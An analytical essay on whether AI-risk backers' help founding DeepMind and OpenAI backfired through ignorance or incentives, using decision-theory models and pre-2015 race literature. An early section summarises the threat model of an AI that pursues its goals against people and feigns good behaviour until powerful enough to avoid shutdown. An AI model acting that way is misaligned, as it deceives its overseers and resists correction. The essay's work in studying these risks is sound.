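# Were early AI-risk backfires failures of strategic knowledge or of incentives?

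## The episodes in question and the two explanations

Between 2010 and 2015, people who believed that advanced artificial intelligence might destroy humanity helped start, fund and find investors for companies that set out to build it, chiefly DeepMind and OpenAI. Within about ten years, those companies and their offshoots were competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander (2023) recalled that a race was the big thing AI safety people had been trying to avoid in the early 2010s.

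A backfire is an action meant to reduce AI risk that increases it. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), Ben Hoffman argued that OpenAI, then little more than a year old, was an example. He wrote that donors who could not do the technical work gave money instead, and that the money made the problem worse. Some people in the field agree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews from that year in which AI safety people were asked what mistakes their movement had made. There was no consensus, but support for the leading AGI companies, with the race that followed, was among the more common answers.

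If the charge is right, the founders and donors may have lacked strategic knowledge, which is knowledge of how actions change the course of AI development. Or incentives may have decided what they did. Incentives here are what a person gains or loses from a choice apart from its effect on the world, such as money, control or standing. If ignorance did the damage, paying for strategic research before 2015 might have prevented it. But if incentives were the cause, the founders would have acted the same way even after reading and praising that research.

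### Who gave the warnings

The warnings came mostly from two small groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He had been writing about human extinction and superintelligent machines since the early 2000s, and his book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience in 2014.

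In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) set out the institute's case in a few pages. A machine good enough at AI research could improve itself, and each improvement would help it find the next. They suspected this would happen fast because they thought software was the bottleneck. By the time someone wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies of it at high speed. They argued that such a system could harm people without malice, because it would pursue whatever goal it had, and nearly any goal takes energy and materials that people also need. It might behave well until it grew powerful, because its makers would otherwise destroy it.

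Their remedy was to build Friendly AI, a machine whose benevolent motives would stay fixed while it improved itself. They thought a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce, given the technology's benefits and the competitive advantage it offered. So the group most alarmed about AI was also promoting the development of the kind it thought was right. Wei Dai, who first argued against the institute's plan in 2004, holds in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that the plan predictably inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race. Steven Byrnes, replying to Dai, is sceptical. He guesses that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expected the institute to build nothing powerful, and he sees a better case for blaming Yudkowsky's talks and introductions, which made the subject look important.

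### Chronology

- 2010: Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London, after an introduction from Yudkowsky to the investor Peter Thiel.
- January 2014: Google bought DeepMind.
- 11 December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI. OpenAI (2015) was a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, Thiel's among them, and its founders wrote that human-level AI could do society enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly".
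- 2021: Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, which they presented as a more careful lab.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT. By February it had helped Microsoft to launch a chatbot of its own.
- June 2026: Anthropic asked AI developers to build a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause, in case AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.
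- July 2026: 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Pacing means slowing the development of AI so that safety work can keep up.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei called for pacing in an essay, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours, by the count of Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
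- 30 November 2026: Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

### What a founder might not have known

A safety-motivated lab is one whose founders gave the danger of AI as a reason for starting it. The usual argument for such a lab is that somebody will build AGI, that most of the people trying do not take the danger seriously, and that it would be better if someone who does take it seriously built it first.

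Founding a new lab can raise the risk of catastrophe even if the lab is safer than its rivals. Let R be the chance of catastrophe if the lab never opens. If it does open, it has a chance q of being first, in which case the chance of catastrophe falls to S. But a new competitor also makes everyone hurry, which adds d to the risk whoever is first. The total risk with the lab is qS + (1 − q)R + d, so founding it lowers the risk only if q(R − S) is greater than d. To use invented numbers, suppose R is 80%, S is 40%, and q is 25%. The chance that the safer lab is first then lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. If the extra hurry adds 12, the lab has backfired, raising the total risk by 2 points despite being half as risky as its rivals.

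The founder could be ignorant of any quantity in that sum, and "strategic knowledge" covers four rather different things.

People who had thought about the danger for years disagreed widely about its size. One of Yudkowsky's critics pointed to a 2008 survey that apparently put the risk of an AI disaster before 2100 at 5%, whereas Yudkowsky wrote as though any project that went ahead without a full theory of safety would kill everyone.

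R also depends on what rivals intend, and is high only if the other projects are careless and would go ahead anyway. Hoffman thought DeepMind in 2015 was a poor example of a careless rival because it had put resources into safety, and with a comfortable lead it could have stopped to check its work without falling behind.

The d in the sum is the reaction to a new lab. It seems the easiest part to leave out, because the founder's good intentions don't affect it. Hoffman argued that OpenAI took away DeepMind's lead and, by publishing its research, made it easier to create further competitors. Later events fit his argument fairly well. Alexander noted that within months of OpenAI's language models, at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones, and that small startups soon matched OpenAI's image generator. He concluded that nobody had gained a commanding lead and everyone had moved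 forward together.

Finally, S is a founder's forecast of their own conduct in five years, made before the financial pressure begins. When OpenAI opened, it promised that its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and it created a company in which investors could earn a capped profit. If the need for money had raised S from 40% to 60% in the example above, the lab would have lost half of its benefit, even if everyone had been just as sincere on the day it opened.

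### What a founder stood to gain

Different kinds of incentive also need to be separated, because their remedies differ. Profit is the obvious one, and OpenAI's founders evidently anticipated it, since they chose a non-profit. Competition is another, because even a non-profit can race, meaning that it develops AI faster or with less care than it would without rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Its signatories feel that pressure themselves, but the claim is also a convenient one for an employee of a racing company to believe.

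The remaining incentive is personal: ambition, standing, and the wish to be the one in control. It affected people who had no company to run. Yudkowsky writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that AGI researchers lose status by being cautious. A researcher who says "I'm ready to write code, just give me the funding" gets some credit, while one who admits to not yet knowing how to do it safely gets none.

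A founder may fear a rival's victory because it means losing the prize, or because the rival's AI might kill everyone. Only the first fear should count as an incentive, because the second is a belief about the world that strategic research could in principle correct. Both fears produce the same competitive behaviour, and quite possibly founders could not always tell which one they were acting on.

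### Knowing the argument and rejecting it

Both explanations assume that the founders would have held back if they had understood the situation and had nothing to gain. Some of them may have understood it well and still disagreed that they should hold back.

Legg is the best early example because he disagreed publicly, in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, two years before DeepMind existed. He objected that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also argued that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so he told Yudkowsky, "I think it's unlikely that you'll be first". Yudkowsky answered that safety can't be added afterwards as a separate module, and that a problem doesn't get easier because a rival is close. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that there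 is no point in arriving sooner at a bad outcome. Legg did not change his position. He said most AI researchers he spoke to thought that worrying about AGI safety was nuts, and if somebody was going to switch on a powerful AGI, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety. He said his aim was to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI.

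Legg's argument was a real one, and he had plainly heard the other side. In terms of the sum above, he had a view about R, S and q but did not mention d. The exchange therefore gives some support to the knowledge explanation too, because a founder can know the case against building AGI, reject it for considered reasons, and still not have asked how his own entry would affect everyone else.

Much later, Amodei gave a similar account of himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided that people were wrong to treat AI as a gamble with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how its builders behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he adds that abstaining would have deprived humanity of the benefits or left the technology to authoritarian powers. This is a memoir by the head of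 a large AI company, so it deserves less weight than a comment Legg wrote before he had a company.

The evidence of sincere disagreement is weaker for OpenAI. Hoffman asked many people in the AI risk community about it and found nobody willing to defend the founders' original idea as their own opinion. Alexander worked out some respectable arguments for OpenAI's speed in the 2020s. One is that careful developers with a two-year lead should save it and spend it on safety just before AI becomes dangerous, when the extra time is most useful. But he said that he was guessing and had not asked anyone at OpenAI. An outsider's arguments from seven years later show that a sincere case was possible, but they are weak evidence that anyone acted on it.

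### What each explanation predicts

| | Founders lacked strategic knowledge | Incentives decided | Founders sincerely disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the analysis exist before 2015? | No, or only in scraps | Makes no difference | Yes, at least in outline |
| Did the founders have it? | No | They had it or could easily have got it | Yes, and they could restate it fairly |
| How did they answer warnings? | With surprise, questions and changes of plan | With agreement in words and no change in conduct; their reasons shifted as their interests did | With a counterargument that stayed steady and came before the money |
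| Did better-informed founders later behave differently? | Yes: fewer new labs, or labs that held back | No, unless restraint was cheap or bound their rivals too | Only if new evidence bore on their counterargument |

The table is a simplification. For example, one version of the knowledge explanation could still be true even if the analysis existed. Dai thinks there were good enough arguments against the institute's plan at the time, even without later discoveries about how hard AI safety would be. By his account, the institute and its supporters argued against them, so the community never came to take them for granted, and people whose job was to think about strategy did not press the point. If he is right, too few people were willing to push an unwelcome conclusion, and more papers alone might not have helped much.

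Incentives also work through beliefs, so the last two columns are hard to separate. Yudkowsky's essay is partly a confession on this point. Late in 2002 he saw that the AI designs he had been proposing since 1997 would have been lethal, so far as they were coherent, and that he had built careful arguments for going ahead at full speed. Like other AGI researchers, he used to say that slower projects would lose to careless ones. He thinks researchers say this because they can vividly imagine a rival's name in the headlines but cannot imagine the deaths. Yet he stopped because he had understood something new, which supports the knowledge explanation. But this is one man's report, written six years after the event, and he had no investors to repay.

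The best ways to tell a sincere argument from a convenient one are probably to look at when someone made it and what they gave up by doing so. Legg made his argument before DeepMind existed, which counts in his favour, though he already wanted to build AGI. The 2026 calls for pacing are harder to judge. Amodei attributes his to the sudden speed of AI progress since that summer, which is what someone who had changed his mind on the evidence would say. But Berkowitz points out that Congress was threatening a crackdown at the time, and David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

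The bottom row of the table has a further weakness. Anthropic's founders in 2021 knew far more than DeepMind's did in 2010, but they also faced a different choice. Two well-funded labs were already racing, so a third would speed up the race less than the second had, and there was far more money to be made. If Anthropic's founders behaved like their predecessors, it could be because knowledge does not restrain people, or because the same knowledge was no longer a reason for restraint by 2021.

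## When more research could have changed the outcome

Decision theorists put a number on how much knowledge matters to a particular choice. They call it the value of information, and it is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Suppose someone has to pick an action a without knowing the state of the world s, and U(a, s) is how well things turn out. If E stands for the average over the possible states, the most that research on s could be worth is

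E[maxₐ U(a, s)] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)].

The term to the left of the minus sign is the average result for a person who always learns s first and then picks the best action for it. The term to the right is the result of picking the one action that looks best on average. Health researchers use this formula to decide which studies are worth funding, and *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains the intuition behind it, which is that information only has value if it changes the decision. The guide's example is a policy worth adopting if it prevents more than 500 strokes. If the current estimate is 900, a study that could lower it no further than 700 has no value, however well the researchers do it.

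### A founder who wants only what is best for the world

The same reasoning applies to founding a lab, again with invented numbers. The lab is worth +5 to the world if it is benign and −10 if it provokes a race, and not founding it is worth 0. The chance of a race is 30%. Without research, founding the lab has an expected value of 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5, so a public-spirited founder goes ahead. That decision is correct given what the founder knows, even though it has a 30% chance of doing great harm.

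If the founder could find out in advance which kind of lab it would be, they would go ahead only in the benign cases, and the expected result would be 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. Perfect information would add 3, all of it from the 30% of cases in which the founder would now stay out.

The gain is that big because the decision was close. *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* (2025) proves that any experiment is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the options beforehand. If the chance of a race were 5%, founding would look worth 4.25 and perfect information would add 0.5. If it were 70%, a public-spirited founder would already be staying out, and the research would be worth 1.5 because it would sometimes show that a lab was safe to start. So besides deterring founders, strategic research could also have given somebody the confidence to found another lab.

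### A founder with something to gain

Founders usually benefit personally from founding a lab. If this private benefit is b, measured in the same units as the lab's value to the world, the founder values a benign lab at 5 + b and a race at b − 10. If b is 12, a founder who is certain of causing a race still gains 2 and founds the lab. Above b = 10, even perfect information doesn't change the decision, so its value to the world falls from 3 to 0.

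If b is below 10, the founder would still stop if certain of a race, so the world has as much to gain from the research as before. The founder has less to gain, because stopping now means giving up b. Perfect information is worth only 0.3 × (10 − b) to them, or 0.6 if b is 8. That seems a good reason not to leave the research to founders. *Constraining to Motivate* (2021) has a similar result in a model of policymakers. A policymaker whose aims differ from the public's values information less than one who shares them, and sometimes goes without information that the other would acquire.

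Real studies are also wrong some of the time. Suppose a study is right 80% of the time, whether or not a race would follow. It produces a warning in 38% of cases: 24% in which a race would follow and 14% in which it wouldn't. After a warning, the chance of a race is therefore 24/38, or 63%, and founding is worth about −4.5 to the world. The warning stops the founder only if b is below about 4.5. If the founder heeds the warning, the study is worth 1.7 to the world, because it avoids a loss of 10 in 24% of cases and gives up a gain of 5 in 14%.

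| Private benefit b | How often a study must be right before a warning stops the founder | Value to the world of a study that is right 80% of the time | Value to the world of perfect information | Value to the founder of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 1.7 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 78% | 1.7 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 94% | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 12 | Never enough | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the founder has b = 8 and there is no study, the world can expect 0.5. If a donor pays for the 80% study, nothing changes, because the founder would ignore a warning. If somebody instead lowers b to 4, perhaps by insisting on a non-profit in which the founder has no special control, nothing changes either, because without a warning the founder still thinks the lab is a good idea. If both happen, the world gains 1.7. There is no sensible way to divide that gain between the research and the weaker incentive.

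In this example, knowledge and incentives multiply, so asking which one was responsible can be a badly formed question. It has a clear answer only at the extremes, where ignorance caused the harm if b was near 0 and incentives did if b was above 10. In between, a good enough study could have changed the outcome without any change in incentives. But at b = 8 it would have to be right 94% of the time, which is hard to achieve when forecasting how Google will react to a new competitor. Nobody has measured b for any of the founders of DeepMind or OpenAI.

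A founder's hopes can also affect the 30%. Suppose the founder initially puts the chance of a race at 10%. After the same warning they will put it at 31%, and founding still looks worth about 0.4, so they go ahead even with b at 0. From outside, this founder looks just like one who read the warning and didn't care. The 10% could be wishful thinking, or an honest disagreement of the kind Legg had with Yudkowsky.

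### Donors, recruits and governments

Founders need other people, and some of those people have much less to gain. OpenAI relied on its donors' pledges. If a founder with b = 12 can't start without a donor who only wants to do good, the donor is the person to show the study to. If the donor reads the warning and keeps the money, the study is worth 1.7 again, even though the founder ignored it. Recruits have the same power if the lab can't find equally good replacements.

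Persuading a helper to withdraw works only if that helper is hard to replace. If a donor withdraws for fear of a race, an investor without that fear may take their place, and the lab then opens anyway with fewer careful people around it. That raises S, the risk of catastrophe if this lab is the first to build AGI. So research that persuades only the most conscientious helpers could make things slightly worse.

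A government can stop every founder in its territory at once. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a career guide to such work, gives examples of governments and international bodies acting on speculative research. After writing a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something equally final), the philosopher Toby Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office and contributed to a report that called for AI regulation. A much less encouraging example is Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which predicted imminent famine in 1968. The fears were wildly overblown, but many Indian states went on to require sterilisation for access to water, ration cards and medical care, and China introduced its one-child policy.

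Ehrlich's readers thought his forecast was more reliable than it was, and the arithmetic above doesn't account for that kind of mistake. If founders mistook a coin toss for research and obeyed it, the toss would stop half of all labs, good and bad alike, and lower the expected result from 0.5 to 0.25. With these numbers, a study that people always obey has to be right at least 54% of the time to do more good than harm.

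### Why a founder might discount a warning

Advice is also worth less when the adviser and the listener want different things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models an informed adviser and a listener whose action affects them both. If their aims differ, the adviser has a motive to exaggerate and the listener knows it. In equilibrium the adviser reveals only roughly where the truth lies, and the closer their aims are, the more the listener can learn. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, the adviser can reveal everything when their interests are identical, but the advice conveys no information when their interests are directly opposed.

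Suppose an adviser knows for certain whether the lab would provoke a race, but dislikes any new lab, benign or not, by an amount c. If c is less than 5, the adviser still prefers a benign lab to none and has no reason to lie. If c is more than 5, the adviser warns every time. The founder knows this, so learns nothing from the warning and founds the lab, including in the 30% of cases in which the warning is true.

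The people best placed to warn founders between 2010 and 2015 had aims of their own. MIRI hoped to build Friendly AI itself, and DeepMind had an obvious interest in OpenAI not existing. A founder could reasonably have discounted a warning from either, even if it was right. This complicates the table of predictions above, because a founder who ignored a sound warning might have been neither ignorant nor greedy.

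Evidence that the founder can check partly avoids this problem. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate family of economic models in which an adviser can withhold information but can't fake it. A rival's published budget would count as evidence no matter who pointed to it. But a forecast of how that rival will respond to a new lab is mostly judgement, and the founder has to decide whose to trust.

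The adviser's choice of what to study also matters. Deimen and Szalay (2017) modelled an expert who decides what to learn before giving advice. If the expert learns only what serves their own aims, the decision-maker discounts the advice, which causes losses. But in some situations the expert does better to learn things equally useful to both, and then asking for advice works better than handing over the decision. Perhaps people worried about AI would have got further with founders by studying questions founders already had, such as how long a technical lead lasts.

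### Several possible founders

When several people could each found a project, the least worried of them decides whether it goes ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who want only the common good, any of whom could start a project that would affect everyone. Each starts it if they think it would be beneficial. If the project is harmful, and each of N people independently has a chance p of misjudging it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five people and a 10% chance of error each, that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

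Their clearest historical case is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

This is a failure of knowledge in which nobody is selfish or unusually foolish. Research would help by lowering p, each person's chance of error. Halving p to 5% would reduce the chance that somebody goes ahead from 41% to 23%. But with ten possible founders instead of five, that chance would be 40% even with p at 5%. And if one of them has a private benefit above 10, it is 100% whatever the others know.

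Persuading a single founder is therefore worth less than the 3 in the example. If there is a 50% chance that somebody else would start an equivalent lab anyway, perfect information for this founder is worth only 1.5 to the world. In a group, information can also do harm. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) credits the economists Morris and Shin with showing in 2002 that public information can reduce welfare when private and social interests diverge, and the same happens in some models of technology races.

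One remedy is for the possible founders to pool what they know, though people often still disagree after a thorough briefing. A founder can also reason alone, by asking what the project is probably worth given that everyone else has looked at it and declined. In one version of the model, where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each of four people should act only if the project looks better than doing nothing by at least 1. The founders can also defer to the group, for example by voting. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action.

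*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working paper from Bostrom's Oxford institute, set out the model, the formula and the remedies before OpenAI existed. A founder who understood it would have had a reason for caution even without new facts about AI.

It is less clear how well the model fits AI labs. It assumes that a project has the same value whoever undertakes it, but the argument for a safety-motivated lab is that it matters who builds AGI. A founder could accept the mathematics and still say it doesn't apply to them, though five people might each think so. The model also assumes that people's errors are independent, but people who read the same blogs and go to the same conferences probably make the same mistakes. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the 41% would fall back to 10%, and a single good study could correct everybody at once.

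Others doubt that the curse does much damage. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if people had always deferred to their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, would presumably have lost a vote among those with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues add that successful mavericks may be easier to remember. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on their concession. According to *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the problem. That may be right, but they first have to realise that they are in this situation, and strategic research can help them do so.

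### Whether anyone could have done the research

All the figures so far rest on the assumption that somebody could have produced a decent study in time. *Which questions can't we punt* sorts questions of AI strategy by whether the answer can wait. The question of how a new lab would affect its rivals couldn't wait, because nobody could observe the effect until the lab existed.

MIRI (2013), in a post about its plans for that year, was already pessimistic about funding strategic research. It thought more of this research would be very valuable if the quality was high, and one of its researchers, Carl Shulman, was to spend nearly the whole year on it, but most of the research budget would go elsewhere. Very few people knew enough to contribute, and newcomers struggled to catch up because most of the existing analysis hadn't been written up clearly. Mathematics also attracted academic attention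 more easily. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it, while work on strategy rested on assumptions that other academics often didn't share. So incentives had some influence on how much strategic knowledge existed, apart from any influence on how founders used it.

In 2019 Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson argued for more strategy research, which they defined as high-level research on how best to achieve a high-level goal. They were writing for Convergence, a new organisation that meant to do this research, so they had an interest in the conclusion. Strategy research sits between research on values, which sets the goal, and research on tactics, which works out how to carry out a plan. They worried that people who skip it still have a strategy, but a crude one they have never examined. Their example is the rule that when something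 seems important, you should try to persuade influential people of it. That rule roughly describes what Yudkowsky was doing when he introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel.

They expected the value of each kind of research to follow an S-curve. Progress is slow at first because the goal is unclear and the problems are tangled together, speeds up as each answer raises better questions, and slows again when the big questions are either settled or hopeless. Since people working on existential risk roughly agreed on the goal but not on how to reach it, they thought the next dollar should go to strategy research. Acting without it could backfire in ways that were hard to predict or reverse. A mistake in strategy research would do less damage, because it is further from action and leaves more time for correction.

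Rozendal and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in their own case. They wrote that information is valuable only if it eventually affects the world, and that perhaps there was already enough strategic knowledge but only a few people willing and able to act on it. In that case, the money would do more good if it went to lobbying or to giving more influence to people who make good decisions. They found it hard to judge whether this was true. They also noted that too much talk of uncertainty could hold back careful people while careless ones took the lead.

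Their critics mostly doubted that the research could succeed. A commenter called Max thought there was little room for useful strategy research without practical data, and that people working on existential risk had already used up most of it. If more such research were so valuable, he would have expected the money spent at places like Bostrom's institute to have produced more visible results over the previous five years. He would rather have paid for duller work, such as better figures on AI funding or interviews with US officials about how they understood AI. Convergence agreed that strategy with no data was useless, but replied that a small amount of data could help a great deal.

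On another forum, a critic told Rozendal and colleagues that nobody could predict well enough in these fields for the research to be very useful. Someone else thought public strategy research probably did net harm, because good work would spread dangerous ideas and bad work would confuse people. Rozendal gave the paper on the unilateralist's curse as a counterexample. It is a good one because the paper needed hardly any data and is hard to misuse.

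The complaint about prediction has held up better. *Good research takes are not sufficient for good strategic takes* attributes the difficulty to a lack of feedback, since people reasoning about the long term can't easily tell whether they are talking nonsense. Even in 2026, 80,000 Hours guessed that only dozens of people did dedicated research of this kind on AI, and warned newcomers that they might struggle to make progress and to influence decision-makers.

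*We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, a post written after the rise of large language models, suggests that the critics were right about the past. Its author had long thought strategy mostly intractable, but changed their mind when AGI began to look five to ten years away, because forecasting over ten years is much easier than over twenty or more. If so, the founders of 2010 and 2015 made their choices when the research was much harder.

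But the author made an exception for a few basic insights that had seemed straightforward all along, including that an additional AGI developer is generally bad. Asking how efforts to reduce risk could backfire is also among the first steps in the method that Convergence Analysis later published. So before 2015, people could probably have reached the idea that a new lab might do harm with little research. Showing how likely the harm was would have taken much more, and in the example, a founder with a lot to gain would have needed to see that evidence.

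## What had been published about AI races before 2015

Yudkowsky (2006) cited little in his chapter on AI for an academic book about global catastrophes because, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on the subject as of January that year. By July 2013 there were enough to survey. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2013) summarised proposals for dealing with the danger, from ignoring it to banning AGI outright, and had more than 250 references. Most of the writing about races appeared between those two dates, so DeepMind's founders had much less to read in 2010 than OpenAI's did in 2015.

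### Arguments about racing, 2008 to 2013

Yudkowsky gave more or less the knowledge explanation near the start of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He thought few people would knowingly push a button that would cause a global catastrophe, so he worried more about people who were confident that the button did something else.

He then sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Giving up AI altogether would require everyone, which he thought impossible. Passing laws or changing public opinion would require a majority, and usually decades of work and some luck. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money. He remarked that a hundred million dollars is hard to raise, but vastly easier than global political change. He also thought that the first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement would probably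 determine the outcome. If so, a well-behaved majority would offer no protection, and some group would have to succeed with Friendly AI at its first attempt, before any less careful project finished.

A rich reader who accepted all this had a reason to start a lab. Yudkowsky discussed strategy without considering how rivals would react to one more project (the d in the founder's sum). Anyone who says the founders ignored the literature has to account for the fact that one of its best-known pieces encouraged them to build.

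Carl Shulman was more cautious about rivalry. In the 2008 comment thread where Legg defended building AGI, under Yudkowsky's essay, Shulman wrote that it isn't necessarily wrong to cut back on precautions to beat someone more reckless, because arms races are nasty, but that people go wrong when they use the argument in a biased way. Legg was still posting in the thread, so he probably saw the comment.

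Authors were also debating whether to slow AI down through regulation. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, reported that opponents thought competition between jurisdictions would defeat such regulation, and that they sometimes cited the failures of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman asked where the nuclear comparison fails. He took up the question again with Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who later worked at Bostrom's institute, and they posted a long abstract of their answer in April 2011.

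Shulman and Armstrong (2011), writing about competition between states, didn't expect drones to upset the balance of power, because a country that is slightly behind can still deter attack with older weapons. An intelligence explosion, in which AIs design better AIs at an accelerating rate, would be different. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs three to eight years apart, but if AI progress became fast enough, a lead of a few months could put one state many technological generations ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm a nuclear-armed rival safely.

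They also thought AI was more dangerous to develop than the bomb had been. Everybody would bear the risk of an accident while the winner kept most of the benefit, so each state would be tempted to trade safety for speed. The states that had the lowest estimates of the risk, or were most careless about it, would be more likely to take the lead. This argument is close to the unilateralist's curse, on which Bostrom's institute published a paper two years later.

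The nuclear case offers little guidance on how leaders behave under that temptation, because nobody had to decide whether to accept a serious risk of ending the world to get a decisive weapon. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable.

Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large equipment, but they wrote that AI research requires only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would need to monitor both throughout every country that signed an agreement. A state that cheated successfully might also become too strong to punish. However, they suggested that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage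 without causing a catastrophe, those powers could enforce safety rules on everyone and go slowly from then on. That may be right, but any competitor could use the same argument to justify trying to win first.

They described a mathematical model in which the risk of catastrophe depended partly on the number of competitors. So the idea that new entrants affect everyone's risk was public more than four years before OpenAI opened. But the competitors in their model were governments. A reader asked under the abstract whether a corporate arms race deserved consideration too, and gave IBM as an example. That question was more relevant to the people who later founded AI labs.

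*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, appeared in October 2013, about two years before OpenAI was founded. It modelled competing "teams", which could be companies or countries, and found that more teams and more enmity between them generally made a disaster more likely. It recommended encouraging teams to merge, and it is hard to think of a more direct warning against starting another lab. However, the paper also found that extra teams can make the outcome safer if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. A founder could have cited this exception to justify starting a new lab.

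### Secrecy and openness

OpenAI's founders meant to publish their research, so it matters what they could have read about openness. Early writers mostly asked whether secrecy was possible. For example, in the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, a post in Yudkowsky's long argument with the economist Robin Hanson, someone told Hanson that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was not unheard of.

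Armstrong and colleagues gave reasons both for and against secrecy, so people on either side of an argument about OpenAI could have quoted them. They found that the danger is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, which counts against publishing results. But they also listed sharing technologies and discoveries as one way to build trust, and they warned that secrecy can hinder agreements.

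In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, Bostrom (2017) distinguished between kinds of openness. He argued that openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good, but that openness about source code, science and perhaps capability could tighten the competition until no team could win while using a safety method that caused any delay. The founders of an open lab needed this distinction, but the paper appeared in a journal more than a year after they had started. It didn't depend on any new discovery about AI, so somebody could presumably have written it in 2014.

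### Bostrom's book

*Superintelligence* brought most of these arguments together in 2014. Bostrom asked whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate the world. He thought this depended mainly on how fast AI improved. If an AI went from roughly human ability to something far greater within days, the project that built it would probably reach that level before any other project caught up. If the change took decades, several projects would probably get there at about the same time.

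In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described the dangers of racing and then argued for collaboration. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of that part of the book, reports his main proposals. He thought an international project might need almost unachievable security, including near-total isolation from the rest of the world. He also thought collaboration should start early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most, although few people think the matter is important at that stage. For the time being, he suggested spreading a "common good principle", that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

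Miles Brundage, who later worked on policy at OpenAI, agreed with much of this but objected that many of the proposals depend on recalcitrance being low. Recalcitrance is Bostrom's word for how hard it is to make an AI system more intelligent. If it is high, progress will be gradual and a small lead won't matter much. That weakens the case for rushing to be first, though people at AI companies don't often draw that conclusion, and it also weakens the case for extraordinary measures.

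### What was missing

Perhaps the most important gap was the cost of computing, which later made investors necessary. Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg and Shulman came near the subject in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). They discussed a common argument that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computing, would make processors equal to a human brain cheap by about 2040, and that human-level AI would follow within 30 years. They themselves claimed that AI would arrive more slowly and predictably if it came early than if it came late. They had considered timing and hardware together, but they were forecasting the speed of the change, not how much a founder would need to budget.

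Most of the others seem to have assumed that ideas were scarce and that enough hardware would become available without special effort. Yudkowsky used a hundred million dollars as an example of a sum that was difficult to raise. Shulman and Armstrong expected AI projects to be hard to detect, though data centres costing billions would be difficult to hide. If they had foreseen the cost, they might have been more hopeful about treaties and more worried about investors.

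More research would probably have closed only part of this gap. Someone could have extrapolated the spending of the largest AI projects, but OpenAI found out how much computing it needed largely by trying to build things. This is the best example in the literature of missing strategic knowledge, but it is also among the knowledge that a modest research grant was least likely to produce.

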